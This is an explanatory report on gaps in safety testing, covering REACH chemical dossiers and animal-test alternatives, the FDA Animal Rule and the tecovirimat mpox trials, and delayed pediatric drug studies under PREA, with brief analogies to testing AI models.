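ECHA reports on alternatives to animal testing every three years. Its sixth report, submitted in June 2026, covers registrations from 2008 to July 2025. The consultancy CIRS gives the overall figures in *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives* (2026).

| How companies met data requirements | Share |
|---|---|
| Experimental studies | 31.9% |
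| Read-across | 24.4% |
| Data waiving | 6.4% |
| Weight of evidence | 3.2% |
| Computer models | 2.7% |

The four kinds of adaptation add up to 36.7%, and read-across makes up two-thirds of that. CIRS does not break down the remaining 31.4%. It also describes the figures as shares of registrants, which is probably imprecise, because ECHA's 2023 report counted the share of substances that used each option for each data requirement. The share of dossiers that use read-across for at least one requirement can therefore be higher than 24.4%. An earlier paper, *t4 report*, put it at about 75%.

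CIRS reports that experimental studies are relatively common for simpler questions, such as whether a single dose is poisonous or whether a chemical harms algae. Companies rely more on adaptations, especially read-across, for repeated-dose toxicity, harm to reproduction and cancer. Tests for these effects use the most animals and cost the most, so companies have strong reasons to avoid them. They also cover some of the most serious harms, which are hard to predict without a living animal.

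By contrast, laboratory methods that use cells or tissue have largely replaced animal tests for skin damage, eye damage and skin allergies. Between 2022 and 2025, these methods accounted for 89.4% of new studies on skin irritation and corrosion. Lawmakers had made non-animal methods the standard requirement for these effects, so a company that uses one does not have to argue for an exception. Most of the remaining animal tests for skin allergies involve chemicals that don't suit the laboratory methods or that gave unclear results in them.

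About half of the experimental studies in the database date from before 2009. Reusing them uses no more animals, but it means the 31.9% figure for experimental studies does not measure how much testing REACH has caused. Nor does it measure quality, since an old experiment may be worse evidence than a careful read-across.

### What inspectors find

ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers between 2021 and 2025, according to CIRS's *ECHA releases five-year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026). It issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information. CIRS lists "substantial non-compliance in many dossiers" and a follow-up backlog among the challenges. Most companies failed to provide the required toxicity data for nanoforms (versions of a chemical made of extremely small particles).

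These numbers show that inadequate data are a common problem, but they don't give a failure rate for all registrations, because ECHA looks for dossiers that seem likely to have gaps and one decision can affect several companies with the same substance. By the end of the period, ECHA's checks had covered 34.5% of substances above 100 tonnes. It had also finished a quicker screening of all the high-tonnage dossiers, which should help it find the worst ones.

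Adequate information can also go out of date. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes that companies often fail to update their registrations on time. This matters most for exposure-based waivers, where a new use can remove the reason for skipping a test.

A more basic problem is that some imported chemicals are never registered. The Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026) describes a project in which national inspectors carried out 2,603 checks in 29 European countries and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Such imports are harder to catch when they are sold directly to consumers by post. Because no one had filed a dossier for these substances, the failure has nothing to do with adaptations or animal welfare.

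REACH does not expressly give ECHA the power to revoke a registration for inadequate safety data. ECHA can demand the missing information, but penalties are up to each country. A company that files a poor dossier is therefore much better off than one that files none and is caught.

### Too many animal tests or too little data

Animal-protection groups believe ECHA and the law are too quick to require animal tests. Humane World for Animals complains that animal testing "continues to be a first resort in many cases." It blames long lists of required animal data and regulators who enforce them rigidly. According to Citeline's *Cruelty Free Europe Grieves*, ECHA's Board of Appeal has held that REACH requires animal studies of ingredients used only in cosmetics, despite the EU's ban on animal-tested cosmetics.

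The test for acute poisoning of fish illustrates the groups' case. Laboratories expose fish to a chemical for 96 hours and count how many die. PETA UK's *Report Shows Progress on Chemical Tests* argues that fish cells and computer models can provide similar or more relevant information, but that few companies use them because they fear regulators will reject the results. If PETA is right about the alternatives, these fish suffer for no gain in safety.

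The European Commission's roadmap partly supports this explanation. According to the roadmap, ECHA offers general help before a company submits a dossier but has no mechanism for giving scientific advice on alternative methods. The EU's medicines agency does, so a drug company can find out whether a method is likely to be acceptable before relying on it, while a chemical company largely has to guess. This is one of the easier problems to fix, and no one would have to accept weaker evidence.

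Humane World for Animals also cites, in *Animals still being tested for nothing in the EU, new findings show*, a paper by experts from the Animal-Free Safety Assessment Collaboration. The paper concludes that some tests required under EU law may produce no useful information. The collaboration campaigns for animal-free assessment, so regulators will want to check the argument test by test. But it is the right kind of argument, because if a test would not change any decision about a chemical, lawmakers can drop it without giving up any protection.

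ECHA complains that too many adaptations leave the original safety question unanswered. In 2023 it reported that more animal data had become available on long-term effects, mainly because compliance checks had found inadequate adaptations and led to demands for tests. The increase was in data on harm to the fetus and on repeated doses over months. Animal groups can fairly cite this as evidence that the law causes animal tests, and ECHA can just as fairly reply that companies had been selling these chemicals without adequate data.

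The two complaints are therefore compatible and sometimes concern the same dossier. A poor read-across leaves the public without good information for years and then leads to the animal test it was supposed to prevent. Better read-across arguments at the start would help both sides, as would more non-animal methods like those regulators already accept for skin irritation.

That approach is harder to extend to complex effects. The Commission acknowledges in its roadmap that replacing tests for repeated doses or reproduction is highly challenging, because the non-animal methods provide different information from the animal tests. For instance, cell tests may show that a chemical blocks a hormone without showing whether a child exposed before birth would be healthy. Under the roadmap, the new methods must provide protection equivalent to the current ones. The Commission also promises to strengthen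 efforts to accept animal testing under REACH only as a last resort, which suggests that it does not think the present system fully meets Article 25.

### The abandoned revision

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020 and then postponed it several times. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first draft in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the proposal would not go ahead, because companies needed legal certainty.

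The revision would have dealt with several of the weaknesses above. ChemRadar's *Official Announcement* reports that the plans would have limited registrations to ten years and allowed ECHA to revoke non-compliant ones. They would also have extended notification or registration to polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics. An expiring registration would give a company a reason to keep its data current, even if ECHA never checked its dossier.

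Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that the decision to drop the revision was welcomed by Cefic, the European chemical industry's main association, and by its German counterpart, VCI. Both had recently raised concerns about global competitiveness. The Council's paper describes high energy costs and competition from foreign companies that don't follow EU rules. The point about competition is strong, given how many imported substances inspectors found unregistered. A European company that pays for its tests has a legitimate complaint if a competitor can ship the same chemical into the EU with no data. But that complaint is a better argument for enforcing Article 5 at the border than for leaving ECHA without the power to revoke registrations.

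Critics attribute the outcome partly to lobbying. According to Food Packaging Forum, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry, and 14 with civil society. This is evidence of unequal access, but it doesn't establish why the Commission changed its mind.

The Commission has promised stronger enforcement against imports and now plans to simplify and update REACH through comitology, a procedure in which it changes technical rules with the approval of a committee of member states. Comitology can change the annexes that list the required tests, as PETA UK is asking, but a new power to revoke registrations would almost certainly need full legislation. For now, animal-protection groups therefore have a better chance of getting what they want than regulators who want a stronger penalty for bad data.

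### What "no data, no market" secures

The "no data, no market" rule ensures that a law-abiding company files a dossier before it sells a chemical. The data in the dossier will be adequate only if the company does good work unprompted, or if ECHA checks the dossier and follows up. Filing is still useful because it has made companies collect what they know about more than 12,000 substances, and it lets ECHA look for gaps, which it couldn't do if the information stayed in company archives.

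But the system gives companies little financial reason to submit good data at the start. Suppose, with invented costs, that a standard test costs €400,000. A company with a poor read-across argument can run the test now or submit the argument and hope ECHA doesn't check it. If ECHA doesn't, the company saves the €400,000. If it does, the company has to run the test anyway and spends another €50,000 on the dispute. With a 34.5% chance of a check, the poor argument costs €155,250 on average, which is €244,750 less than testing. On these numbers, testing at the start is cheaper only if the chance of a check is above 89%.

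The real chance is higher than 34.5% for a visibly weak dossier, since ECHA looks for those. A company may also worry about its reputation or lawsuits. Still, a company that submits a poor argument usually faces nothing worse than having to do the test it should have done already. The power to revoke registrations would change little if ECHA used it only against companies that ignored its decisions, because a company could still submit a weak argument, wait for ECHA to object, and then run the test in time to keep its registration.

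It would be more effective for ECHA to assess whether adaptations are adequate before a chemical goes on sale. It could not easily do this for every registration, because companies submit about 3,800 initial registrations a year, many for substances already on the market, while ECHA evaluated a little over 2,000 dossiers a year between 2021 and 2025. Reviewing new substances would be a much smaller task. Only 424 that required hazard information completed registration between 2022 and 2025, or about 140 a year, and 74% of those were in the lowest tonnage band, where the data requirements are fairly light. ECHA could probably review the adaptations for all of them before sale, and a company with a poor read-across argument would then have to improve it or run the test before earning anything from the chemical.

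## Drugs that cannot ethically be tested on people: the FDA's Animal Rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates the evidence for a new drug before anyone may sell it, whereas ECHA generally does not do this for chemicals. American drug law therefore needs a rule for what a company must do when the standard test would be unethical.

Before 1962, a drug's maker had to show the FDA only that the drug was safe. If the agency did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress responded by requiring the FDA's explicit approval before sale, along with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. That normally means trials in which some patients take the drug and others take a placebo or an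 existing treatment.

Nobody can ethically test whether a smallpox drug works in people. The disease killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, and it no longer occurs naturally, so researchers would have to infect healthy volunteers. Treatments for nerve gas and inhaled anthrax raise much the same problem. In 2002 the FDA decided to accept evidence of effectiveness from animals for such drugs. Refusing to approve them would have left doctors without an approved treatment in an attack, and waiving the effectiveness requirement would have meant stockpiling drugs without knowing whether they worked. The ethical objection changes the kind of evidence a company must provide, but the company still can't sell the drug until the FDA finds that evidence sufficient.

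### What the Animal Rule requires

The FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002) sets out and explains the regulations now known as the Animal Rule (21 CFR 314.600 to 314.650 for drugs, and 601.90 to 601.95 for biological products such as vaccines). The rule covers treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances. A company may use the rule only if exposing volunteers to the substance would be unethical and nobody has been able to study the drug after an accident or attack.

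The rule does not apply to any drug that could be approved in another way. In 2000, for example, the FDA needed no special rule to approve the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax. In human studies, the drug had reached blood levels associated with survival in infected animals, and doctors already knew that it cured other infections in people.

FDA officials, not the company, decide whether a human trial would be unethical, so a company cannot exempt itself merely because it finds a trial expensive or awkward. One commenter on the draft rule wanted an ethics board to decide, but the FDA kept the final decision and said that it or the company could consult such boards in difficult cases.

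The animal evidence must meet four criteria:

- Scientists must understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug must work in more than one species expected to respond as humans would, unless a single species is already a well-established model for the human response.
- The studies must measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
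- The data must be good enough to choose an effective human dose.

The first criterion is stricter than the ordinary rule. A company with a good human trial does not have to explain how its drug works. Quinine, for example, was treating malaria long before anyone knew that germs cause disease. But if the only evidence comes from monkeys, understanding the mechanism gives some assurance that the drug will do the same thing in people. One commenter asked the FDA to drop this criterion, and the agency refused.

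Another commenter argued that several independent studies in one species should be enough. FDA replied that repeating a study makes its result more credible but not more relevant to humans. In an invented example, 90% of the drugs that work in people also work in monkeys, but so do 40% of the drugs that fail in people. A drug that starts with an even chance of working in people has a 69% chance after it succeeds in monkeys. Repeating the monkey study adds very little, because it only confirms that the drug works in monkeys. If rabbit studies are equally informative and their errors are unrelated to those of monkey studies, a success in rabbits raises the chance to 84%. If both species give misleading results for the same reason, the rabbit study adds much less.

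The rule does not relax the safety requirements. Volunteers can usually take a smallpox drug without having smallpox, so the company must still test its safety in people. These tests leave some questions open, such as whether the drug interacts badly with the poison or infection.

### Duties after approval

Approval comes with three further requirements. The company must study the drug's benefits and safety in people once such a study becomes feasible and ethical, and it must include a plan for this in its application. If the drug can be used safely only under certain conditions, the FDA must restrict it, for instance to doctors with special training. Patients must also receive, before they take the drug if possible, an explanation that the evidence of its effectiveness came only from animals.

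The Animal Rule defers the human study until after approval. This deferral is easier to defend than most because the FDA has already judged the substitute evidence and the company cannot run the human study until there is an emergency. The FDA may withdraw approval, after a hearing, if the study fails to confirm the benefit or the company does not pursue it diligently. But if the emergency never comes, the approval can rest on animal evidence indefinitely.

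Under the Animal Rule, the FDA cannot approve a drug without evidence that it works, whereas the rules on testing drugs in children allow waivers and deferrals.

### Eighteen products

The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Animal Rule Approvals* lists 18 products, the latest approved in October 2024. This count treats the capsules and injection of the smallpox drug TPOXX as one product and two versions of the nerve-gas drug pyridostigmine as two.

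| Threat | Products | Years of first approval under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 5 | 2012 to 2023 |
| Radiation sickness | 4 | 2015 to 2021 |
| Plague | 3 | 2012 and 2015 |
| Smallpox | 2 | 2018 and 2021 |
| Soman, a nerve agent | 2 | 2003 and 2024 |
| Botulism | 1 | 2013 |
| Cyanide | 1 | 2006 |

The FDA has approved 18 products under the Animal Rule in 24 years. In 2002 it expected about one application every three years, which would have meant eight by now. Still, 18 is a small number for an agency that approves dozens of new drugs a year, and companies have not used the rule as a general way to avoid human trials. At least seven of the 18 were new uses for drugs already on sale, such as the antibiotics for plague, so doctors had long experience of their side effects.

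The rule's narrow scope probably explains much of this. To qualify, a company has to show that a trial would expose healthy people to something likely to kill or permanently disable at least some of them; distress to participants is not enough. One commenter worried that companies would stretch those terms to avoid trials they could run. The FDA shared the concern but also feared that a tight definition would exclude drugs the public needed. It relied partly on its own review of each case to prevent abuse.

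### The case for tecovirimat

Tecovirimat, which SIGA Technologies sells as TPOXX, blocks a protein that smallpox and related viruses need to spread from cell to cell. The FDA approved it for smallpox in July 2018. Because the smallpox virus naturally infects only humans, researchers tested the drug against two related viruses. They gave monkeypox virus to macaques in four studies and rabbitpox virus to rabbits in two, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2026). The evidence therefore relied on substitutes for both the human patient and the smallpox virus.

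The Hospitalist reports that about 95% of the monkeys survived at the effective doses, compared with 5% on placebo. In one study that EMA (2026) describes, 83% of the monkeys survived when treatment began four days after infection, but only 50% survived when it began after six days. All the untreated animals died. Each treated group had only six monkeys, so the difference in survival between them is two animals.

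To choose a human dose, researchers measured drug levels in the blood of monkeys that survived. They then looked for a dose that would keep people's levels at least that high, and settled on 600 milligrams twice a day.

To test safety, researchers randomly assigned 452 volunteers to take that dose or a placebo for 14 days. The safety data behind the approval covered 359 healthy adults, according to *From neglected to notoriety*, a review of mpox research. That is enough to find common side effects but not rare ones. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, a study of 359 people has only about a 30% chance of including at least one such case.

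The FDA states on the drug's label that its effectiveness against smallpox has not been determined in humans, so doctors who read the label know they are relying on a prediction.

### What happened when people caught a related virus

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is related to smallpox but usually milder. In January 2022 the EU authorized tecovirimat for mpox as well as smallpox, cowpox and complications of smallpox vaccination, based largely on the same animal studies. An international mpox outbreak began a few months later, giving researchers patients they could ethically assign to the drug or a placebo. They ran four double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

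| Trial | Patients | Drug / placebo | Median days ill before treatment | Result, drug against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | Mostly children, in hospital in the Democratic Republic of Congo | 295 / 302 | 6 | Lesions resolved in 7 days against 8 |
| STOMP | Adults, mostly men | 275 / 137 | 8 | About 83% against 84% had resolved by day 29 |
| UNITY | Mostly men, in Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland | 238 / 242 | 9 | Complete healing in 17.5 days against 17.6 |
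| PLATINUM-UK | Patients at home in Britain | 18 / 17 | 7 | Lesions resolved in 6 days in both groups |

The patient numbers for PALM007 come from NEJM Clinician, and those for STOMP come from CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*. Most of the other figures come from the EMA. "Resolved" means all the skin lesions had scabbed, peeled or healed. PALM007 patients had clade I, the more dangerous branch of the virus, and the other patients had clade II.

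None of the four trials found a statistically significant benefit. In PALM007, patients on the drug recovered at 1.13 times the rate of those on placebo, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 1.31, so the data are compatible with no effect. In STOMP the ratio was 0.98, and the organizers stopped the trial early because it was very unlikely to show a benefit. PLATINUM-UK recruited only 35 of a planned 500 patients, too few to provide much evidence by itself.

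SIGA argued that the patients had started treatment too late. Tecovirimat stops the virus from spreading through the body, and by the time a rash appears, much of that spread may already have happened. SIGA pointed to PALM007 patients treated within four days of their first symptoms, who recovered at 1.30 times the rate of similar patients on placebo. But the confidence interval again included no effect (0.97 to 1.73), and the analysts chose this group after seeing the results. In STOMP, among patients treated earlier, those on placebo did slightly better than those on tecovirimat.

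A newer monkey study fits the company's explanation. Researchers infected macaques with clade II virus and started treatment 2, 5, 9 or 13 days later. Starting on day 2 reduced lesions most, starting on day 5 helped less, and starting on day 9 or 13 made no difference. Compared with the monkeys, the trial patients started treatment later than the day counts suggest, because researchers counted the monkeys' days from infection but the patients' days from their first symptoms, when they had already been infected for some time.

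EMA accepted that late treatment might explain the failure, but concluded that the monkey data "cannot be a substitute for demonstrated clinical efficacy" in trials. Its outside experts noted that researchers had injected the virus into the monkeys' blood, whereas in people the clade II virus multiplies mainly in moist tissues such as the lining of the mouth or rectum. In March 2026 the agency recommended ending the drug's use for mpox. EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA* records that the European Commission made this binding on May 29, which was 21 months after the first negative trial result.

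The FDA had approved tecovirimat only for smallpox, so the United States had no mpox approval to withdraw. Doctors could still obtain the drug for mpox through an expanded-access program, which supplies unapproved drugs to patients with few other options. They prescribed it to about 7,100 patients, and more than three-quarters recovered without lasting effects. But the program had no placebo group, so nobody can tell how many would have recovered without the drug. The four trials, with about 1,500 patients in total, provided far better evidence. CDC's *Tecovirimat (TPOXX) for Treatment of Monkeypox* reports that the stockpiled drug remains available under the program only to eligible patients.

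### What the mpox trials can say about smallpox

The EU kept the drug's authorization for smallpox, and the drug remains on the FDA's list. EMA reasons that smallpox and mpox take different courses and that people would receive the drug in different circumstances. After a deliberate release of smallpox, doctors would be looking for cases and could treat people much earlier than most mpox patients were treated. Scientists also broadly accept the lethal infection in macaques as a model of human smallpox, and the drug worked in those animals even after lesions had appeared.

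The trials also couldn't test whether the drug improves survival, the benefit that matters most in smallpox. Only 1.7% of the patients in PALM007 died, or about ten people. At that death rate, a trial would need roughly 5,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that halved deaths. Smallpox killed 30% of untreated patients, and at that rate about 240 patients would be enough. The EU requires SIGA to run a controlled trial if smallpox returns, so a fairly small outbreak could show whether the drug saves lives.

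Still, the mpox results should somewhat lower confidence in the smallpox prediction. The monkeys had been infected with the virus that causes mpox, so trials in mpox patients were the closest available check on whether the monkey studies predict what happens in people. European regulators had used those studies to predict a benefit in mpox, and four trials did not find it. Late treatment may explain this, but no trial of early treatment has yet confirmed it.

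The trials also left out many of the patients who most need a treatment. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*, a review of the evidence, concludes that people with advanced HIV and other high-risk groups "remain effectively untested." Resistance to the drug has appeared mainly in patients with severely weakened immune systems who took it for a long time. These patients could also be at high risk in a smallpox outbreak, and studies of healthy monkeys and mostly healthy trial participants cannot show how they would fare.

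### Whether animal evidence misleads

In 2002 the FDA acknowledged "countless examples" of treatments that had worked in animals and then failed in humans. It therefore required an understanding of the mechanism and, in most cases, testing in a second species, much as REACH requires a company using read-across to explain why two chemicals should behave alike. It also required the follow-up study in case the prediction was still wrong.

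Tecovirimat met all four criteria for smallpox, but the European experience with mpox suggests that even evidence of this quality can fail to predict results in patients. It also suggests that follow-up can catch such failures. EMA noticed the problem during a yearly review required by the original authorization, and the EU then removed the use that the trials did not support. But this follow-up depended on an outbreak that happened to supply patients, and nobody can count on a similar opportunity for soman. A regulator that accepted substitute evidence about an AI model would do well to ask how soon anyone could check it.

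One commenter told the FDA that calling these drugs "FDA approved" would mislead patients, who would assume that the drugs had been tested on people. The commenter proposed treating them as experimental drugs, with some of the usual requirements waived in an emergency. The FDA agreed that approval without an explanation would be misleading and changed the draft rule to require that patients be told about the animal evidence. It kept full approval because it thought the rules for experimental drugs would be too difficult to apply in these cases.

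That is a good answer for a patient who can decline the drug, but less so for a soldier under orders, as another commenter pointed out. The FDA replied that the written information and a conversation with a doctor should keep soldiers informed too, but this doesn't give them a choice about taking the drug. The issue was practical, because the first product approved under the rule, in 2003, was the US Army's pyridostigmine, which troops take before a possible soman attack.

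### Replacing the animals

The Animal Rule protects people by shifting the harm to animals. In the tecovirimat studies, researchers gave monkeys a lethal infection and left some untreated for comparison. The rule requires laboratories to follow the Animal Welfare Act, which regulates how they keep and handle animals but does not forbid such experiments.

The FDA has begun to look for alternatives to animal tests in ordinary drug development, where companies use animals mainly to check that a drug is safe enough to try on people. Until 2022, the federal drug statute listed animal tests among the studies a company might have to complete before its first human trial. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which became law that December, replaced this wording with "nonclinical tests." These can still be animal tests, but companies can also use human cells, computer models, or organ chips, which are small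 devices that keep living human cells in conditions like those in an organ.

One reason for change is that animals can be poor guides to safety as well as effectiveness. In 2006, six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after taking an antibody called TGN1412 at a dose about 500 times smaller than one that had appeared safe in monkeys. Researchers later reproduced the dangerous immune reaction in human cells. For a drug like this, a well-chosen cell test could protect volunteers better than the monkey test and avoid harming monkeys.

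In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibodies. That December it proposed letting makers of certain antibodies skip six-month monkey studies if shorter studies and other evidence were enough to assess safety. Animal tests remain lawful and common in 2026, partly because cell tests have trouble detecting complex, long-term effects of drugs, as they do with industrial chemicals. These changes also do little for the monkeys used in smallpox research, because they concern safety testing, while the Animal Rule concerns effectiveness and expressly calls for animal studies.

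Neither the 2022 law nor the FDA's plan lets a company start human trials without adequate safety data. If a company submits results from a liver chip in place of a rat study, the FDA can judge them inadequate and block the trial. The company then has to improve the chip study, run the rat study, or give up on the drug.

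## Medicines left untested in children and pregnant women

Once the FDA has approved a drug based on trials in adults, doctors can also prescribe it to children and pregnant women, because they may use approved drugs for patients and conditions the label doesn't cover. This is known as off-label prescribing. For decades, researchers kept children and women who might become pregnant out of many drug trials to protect them. The drugs went on sale anyway, and these groups took them although no one had worked out the right dose or the likely harms for them. A welfare exemption could create the same gap for AI models if it prevented a safety test but still allowed the model to be released.

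### The FDA's 1977 guideline

Phase 1 drug trials look for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers, and Phase 2 trials look for early signs that the drug works in patients. In 1977, with thalidomide in mind, the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of Phase 1 and early Phase 2. Applied Clinical Trials' *Women and Trials* reports that women could take part once the company had studied the drug's effects on reproduction and had some evidence that it worked. The restriction covered even women who used contraception or whose husbands had had vasectomies.

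Formally, the guideline imposed only a delay, and it made an exception for women with life-threatening diseases. But its effects seem to have gone further. The FDA later recounted that women's health groups argued the policy had "a chilling effect" on access to later trials, and that there were concerns it had also kept out women with life-threatening diseases. People still disagree about how much difference it made. *From Protectionism to Access*, a paper on the dispute, calls the belief that researchers systematically excluded women, to their detriment, "highly controversial."

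In July 1993 the FDA (1993) revised the policy and called for better assessment of how men and women differ in their responses to drugs. Oncology News International's *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don’t Include Women* reports that, of some 4,000 trials checked from the following years, about a quarter still excluded women of childbearing age solely because they might become pregnant. Companies risked very little by excluding these women, but could be sued over an injured baby if they included them. According to BioCentury's *New FDA rule on clinical trial subjects* (2000), the FDA then gave itself the power to halt trials of drugs for life-threatening diseases if they excluded otherwise eligible patients only because of a reproductive risk.

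### Children as "therapeutic orphans"

Doctors who lack trial data on children often scale down the adult dose by weight, which can be fatal. In the 1950s, hospitals gave the antibiotic chloramphenicol to premature babies to prevent infections, and some of the babies turned gray and died. In a Los Angeles trial published in 1959, about 60% of the babies who received only chloramphenicol died, compared with 19% of those who received no antibiotic. Newborns clear the drug so slowly that it builds up to toxic levels. The trial exposed about 60 babies to a deadly treatment, but other hospitals were already using it without any comparison that could have revealed the danger.

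In 1968 the pediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans." Many companies were meeting the 1962 effectiveness requirement by running trials only in adults and printing a disclaimer about children on the label. The U.S. *Senate Report 108-84* attributes the lack of testing partly to the usually small market for children's medicines and to the extra scientific, ethical and practical difficulties of trials in children.

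Surveys of the standard American drug reference book in the early 1970s and around 1990 found that roughly 80% of drugs lacked adequate information for children. RAPS's *Focusing on Pediatric Study Commitments* quotes an FDA official who put the figure at about 50% after Congress had begun to require studies. The figure need not fall to zero, because some drugs are of no use to children.

Congress first tried rewarding companies for testing medicines in children. Since 1997, a company that carries out pediatric studies at the FDA's request has been able to earn six more months of protection from competitors. In 1998 the FDA added a requirement, the Pediatric Rule, but a federal court struck it down in 2002. Karst (2026) explains in *The Dark Side of PREA* that the court thought the agency had exceeded its authority. Congress then gave the FDA that authority in the Pediatric Research Equity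 Act (PREA) of 2003.

### What the Pediatric Research Equity Act requires

PREA requires a company to submit a pediatric assessment with any application for approval of a new active ingredient, use, dosage form (such as a syrup in place of a tablet), dosing schedule or way of taking a drug. The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Research Into Pediatric Uses for Drugs and Biological Products*, requires data adequate to judge safety and effectiveness in every relevant age group and to support a dose for each.

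If a disease and a drug's effects are similar enough in adults and children, the law lets the FDA infer from adult trials that the drug works in children, usually with some extra data such as blood levels in young patients. The FDA may also apply results from one age group to another.

The FDA must grant a full waiver if the company certifies, and the agency finds, that one of three grounds applies:

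- The studies are impossible or highly impracticable, for example because there are too few patients.
- Strong evidence suggests that the drug would be ineffective or unsafe in all pediatric age groups.
- The drug offers children no meaningful benefit over existing treatments and is unlikely to be used in a substantial number of them.

A partial waiver excuses the company from studying a particular age group. The FDA can grant one on the same grounds as a full waiver, or if the company's reasonable attempts to produce a version that the group can take, such as a liquid for infants, have failed. The FDA must publish the company's explanation of that failure.

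These grounds do not include a general objection to experimenting on children, so a company that thinks a trial would be wrong has to show that the trial is impracticable, that the drug is probably unsafe or ineffective for children, or that few children would take it. The last ground resembles exposure-based waiving under REACH and has the same weakness, since doctors may later use the drug more widely. PREA partly deals with this by letting the FDA order studies of a drug already on sale if many children take it for its approved uses and better labeling could help them.

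If the FDA grants a waiver because a drug appears unsafe or ineffective in children, that information must go on the label. This is one of the best parts of the law, because a company can't use evidence of danger to avoid a study and then leave that evidence off the label. The clause doesn't cover waivers granted for other reasons, so a doctor may not know why a drug lacks data on children.

The FDA may also grant a deferral if the drug is ready for adults before the pediatric studies are finished, if researchers should first collect more data on safety or effectiveness, or for "another appropriate reason." The company must provide a study plan, a timeline and evidence that it will work diligently. It then reports its progress every year, and the FDA publishes the reports. The agency can extend the deadline.

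Another large exemption covers drugs for rare diseases, even though many of those diseases begin in childhood. Largely because of such exceptions, fewer than half of the drugs approved between 2015 and 2021 had to be tested in children, according to Healio's *Half of newly approved drugs exempt from pediatric testing* (2024). In 2017, Congress narrowed the exemption for cancer drugs. If a new drug for an adult cancer acts on a molecule that also matters in a childhood cancer, the company now has to study it in children.

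### Why the adult drug stays on sale

If a company misses its deadline, the FDA must send it a noncompliance letter. The company has 45 days to reply, and the FDA posts the letter and the reply online. The FDA may also treat the drug as misbranded, which allows it to ask a court to seize the product or order the company to comply. But PREA forbids the FDA from withdrawing a drug's approval just because a pediatric study is missing.

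This protects adults who depend on the drug and have no part in the company's failure, as well as children who are already taking it off-label and doing well. Karst adds that pediatric studies can cost so much that they make a profitable drug worthless. If the FDA could withdraw approval, some companies might stop selling the drug.

The drawback is that companies lose little by being late. For example, if a pediatric study cost $20 million and the company could earn 8% a year by investing that money elsewhere, delaying the study by 2.9 years would save it about $4 million. If the drug earned $200 million a year from adults and the company couldn't sell it until the study was complete, the same delay would cost it $580 million in sales. These costs and earnings are invented, but 2.9 years is the average extension that McGonigle, Naci and colleagues found in the study described below.

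Until this year, companies did not even risk a fine. A law signed on February 3, 2026, changed that, and Karst sets out the old and new wording side by side. The FDA can now seek financial and criminal penalties, but only if a company has shown "a lack of due diligence," and only after sending it a letter and considering its reply. The FDA cannot seek penalties for a drug that is no longer on the market. An earlier House bill with similar provisions would have limited penalties to failures at least 180 days after enactment, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *HR1262*. If the final law works the same way, no failure before August 2026 can lead to a penalty, so it is too early to know whether the threat of penalties has made companies faster.

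Karst also describes a possible way around PREA. PREA does not cover generic copies, so a company could seek approval for a generic copy of its own drug, then give up the original approval and sell the copy under the old brand name. The company would have to generate new data for the copy, and Karst knows of no company that has used this route. But FDA officials told Karst some years ago that the agency would probably accept such an application for review.

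### How many studies came in late or not at all

McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023. Of these 552 drugs, 179 came with at least one pediatric study still to do. Excluding drugs that companies later discontinued, 222 studies had original deadlines before the end of 2024.

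| Outcome by the end of 2024 | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed by the original deadline | 54 | 24.3% |
| Completed late | 68 | 30.6% |
| Not completed | 100 | 45.0% |

Some of the 100 unfinished studies may still be completed, but many of these drugs have been on sale for a long time. Ten years after approval, companies should have finished 92% of the studies but had finished about 60%.

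The FDA's own figures look better. Its *Pediatric Study Progress* lists 822 studies that were due by the end of 2024, of which companies completed 481 (59%) on time. Its count goes back to 2007 and covers more kinds of application. The main difference is probably that when the FDA extends a deadline, the new date becomes the due date, so a study that arrives three years after the original deadline can still count as on time. McGonigle and colleagues' measure is more useful to a parent who wants to know how long children will go without the data.

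McGonigle and colleagues report that the FDA grants about 70% of requests for extensions, often with public explanations as vague as "additional time required to prepare the study report." The agency can also release a company from a required study altogether. In 2015 it approved rolapitant, a drug for nausea caused by chemotherapy, and required two pediatric studies. It modified them in 2019 and dropped them in 2020 without saying why.

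When the FDA posted letters to three companies in 2013, the companies blamed most of the delay in their pediatric studies on the agency's red tape, according to Pink Sheet's *Pediatric Studies Delayed Mostly By FDA Red Tape, Companies Say* (2013). Pharma Now's *FDA PREA Non-Compliance Letters* reports that the public list had 195 entries by 2026. It is unclear from the available data how much of the delay was the companies' fault.

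Deferring a study until after the drug is on sale can itself make the study harder to do. McGonigle and colleagues point out that families may not want to join a randomized trial, in which their child might get a placebo, if a doctor can prescribe the drug. Companies had finished 71% of the studies that mainly measured how the body handles a drug, but only 47% of those that tested whether the drug worked.

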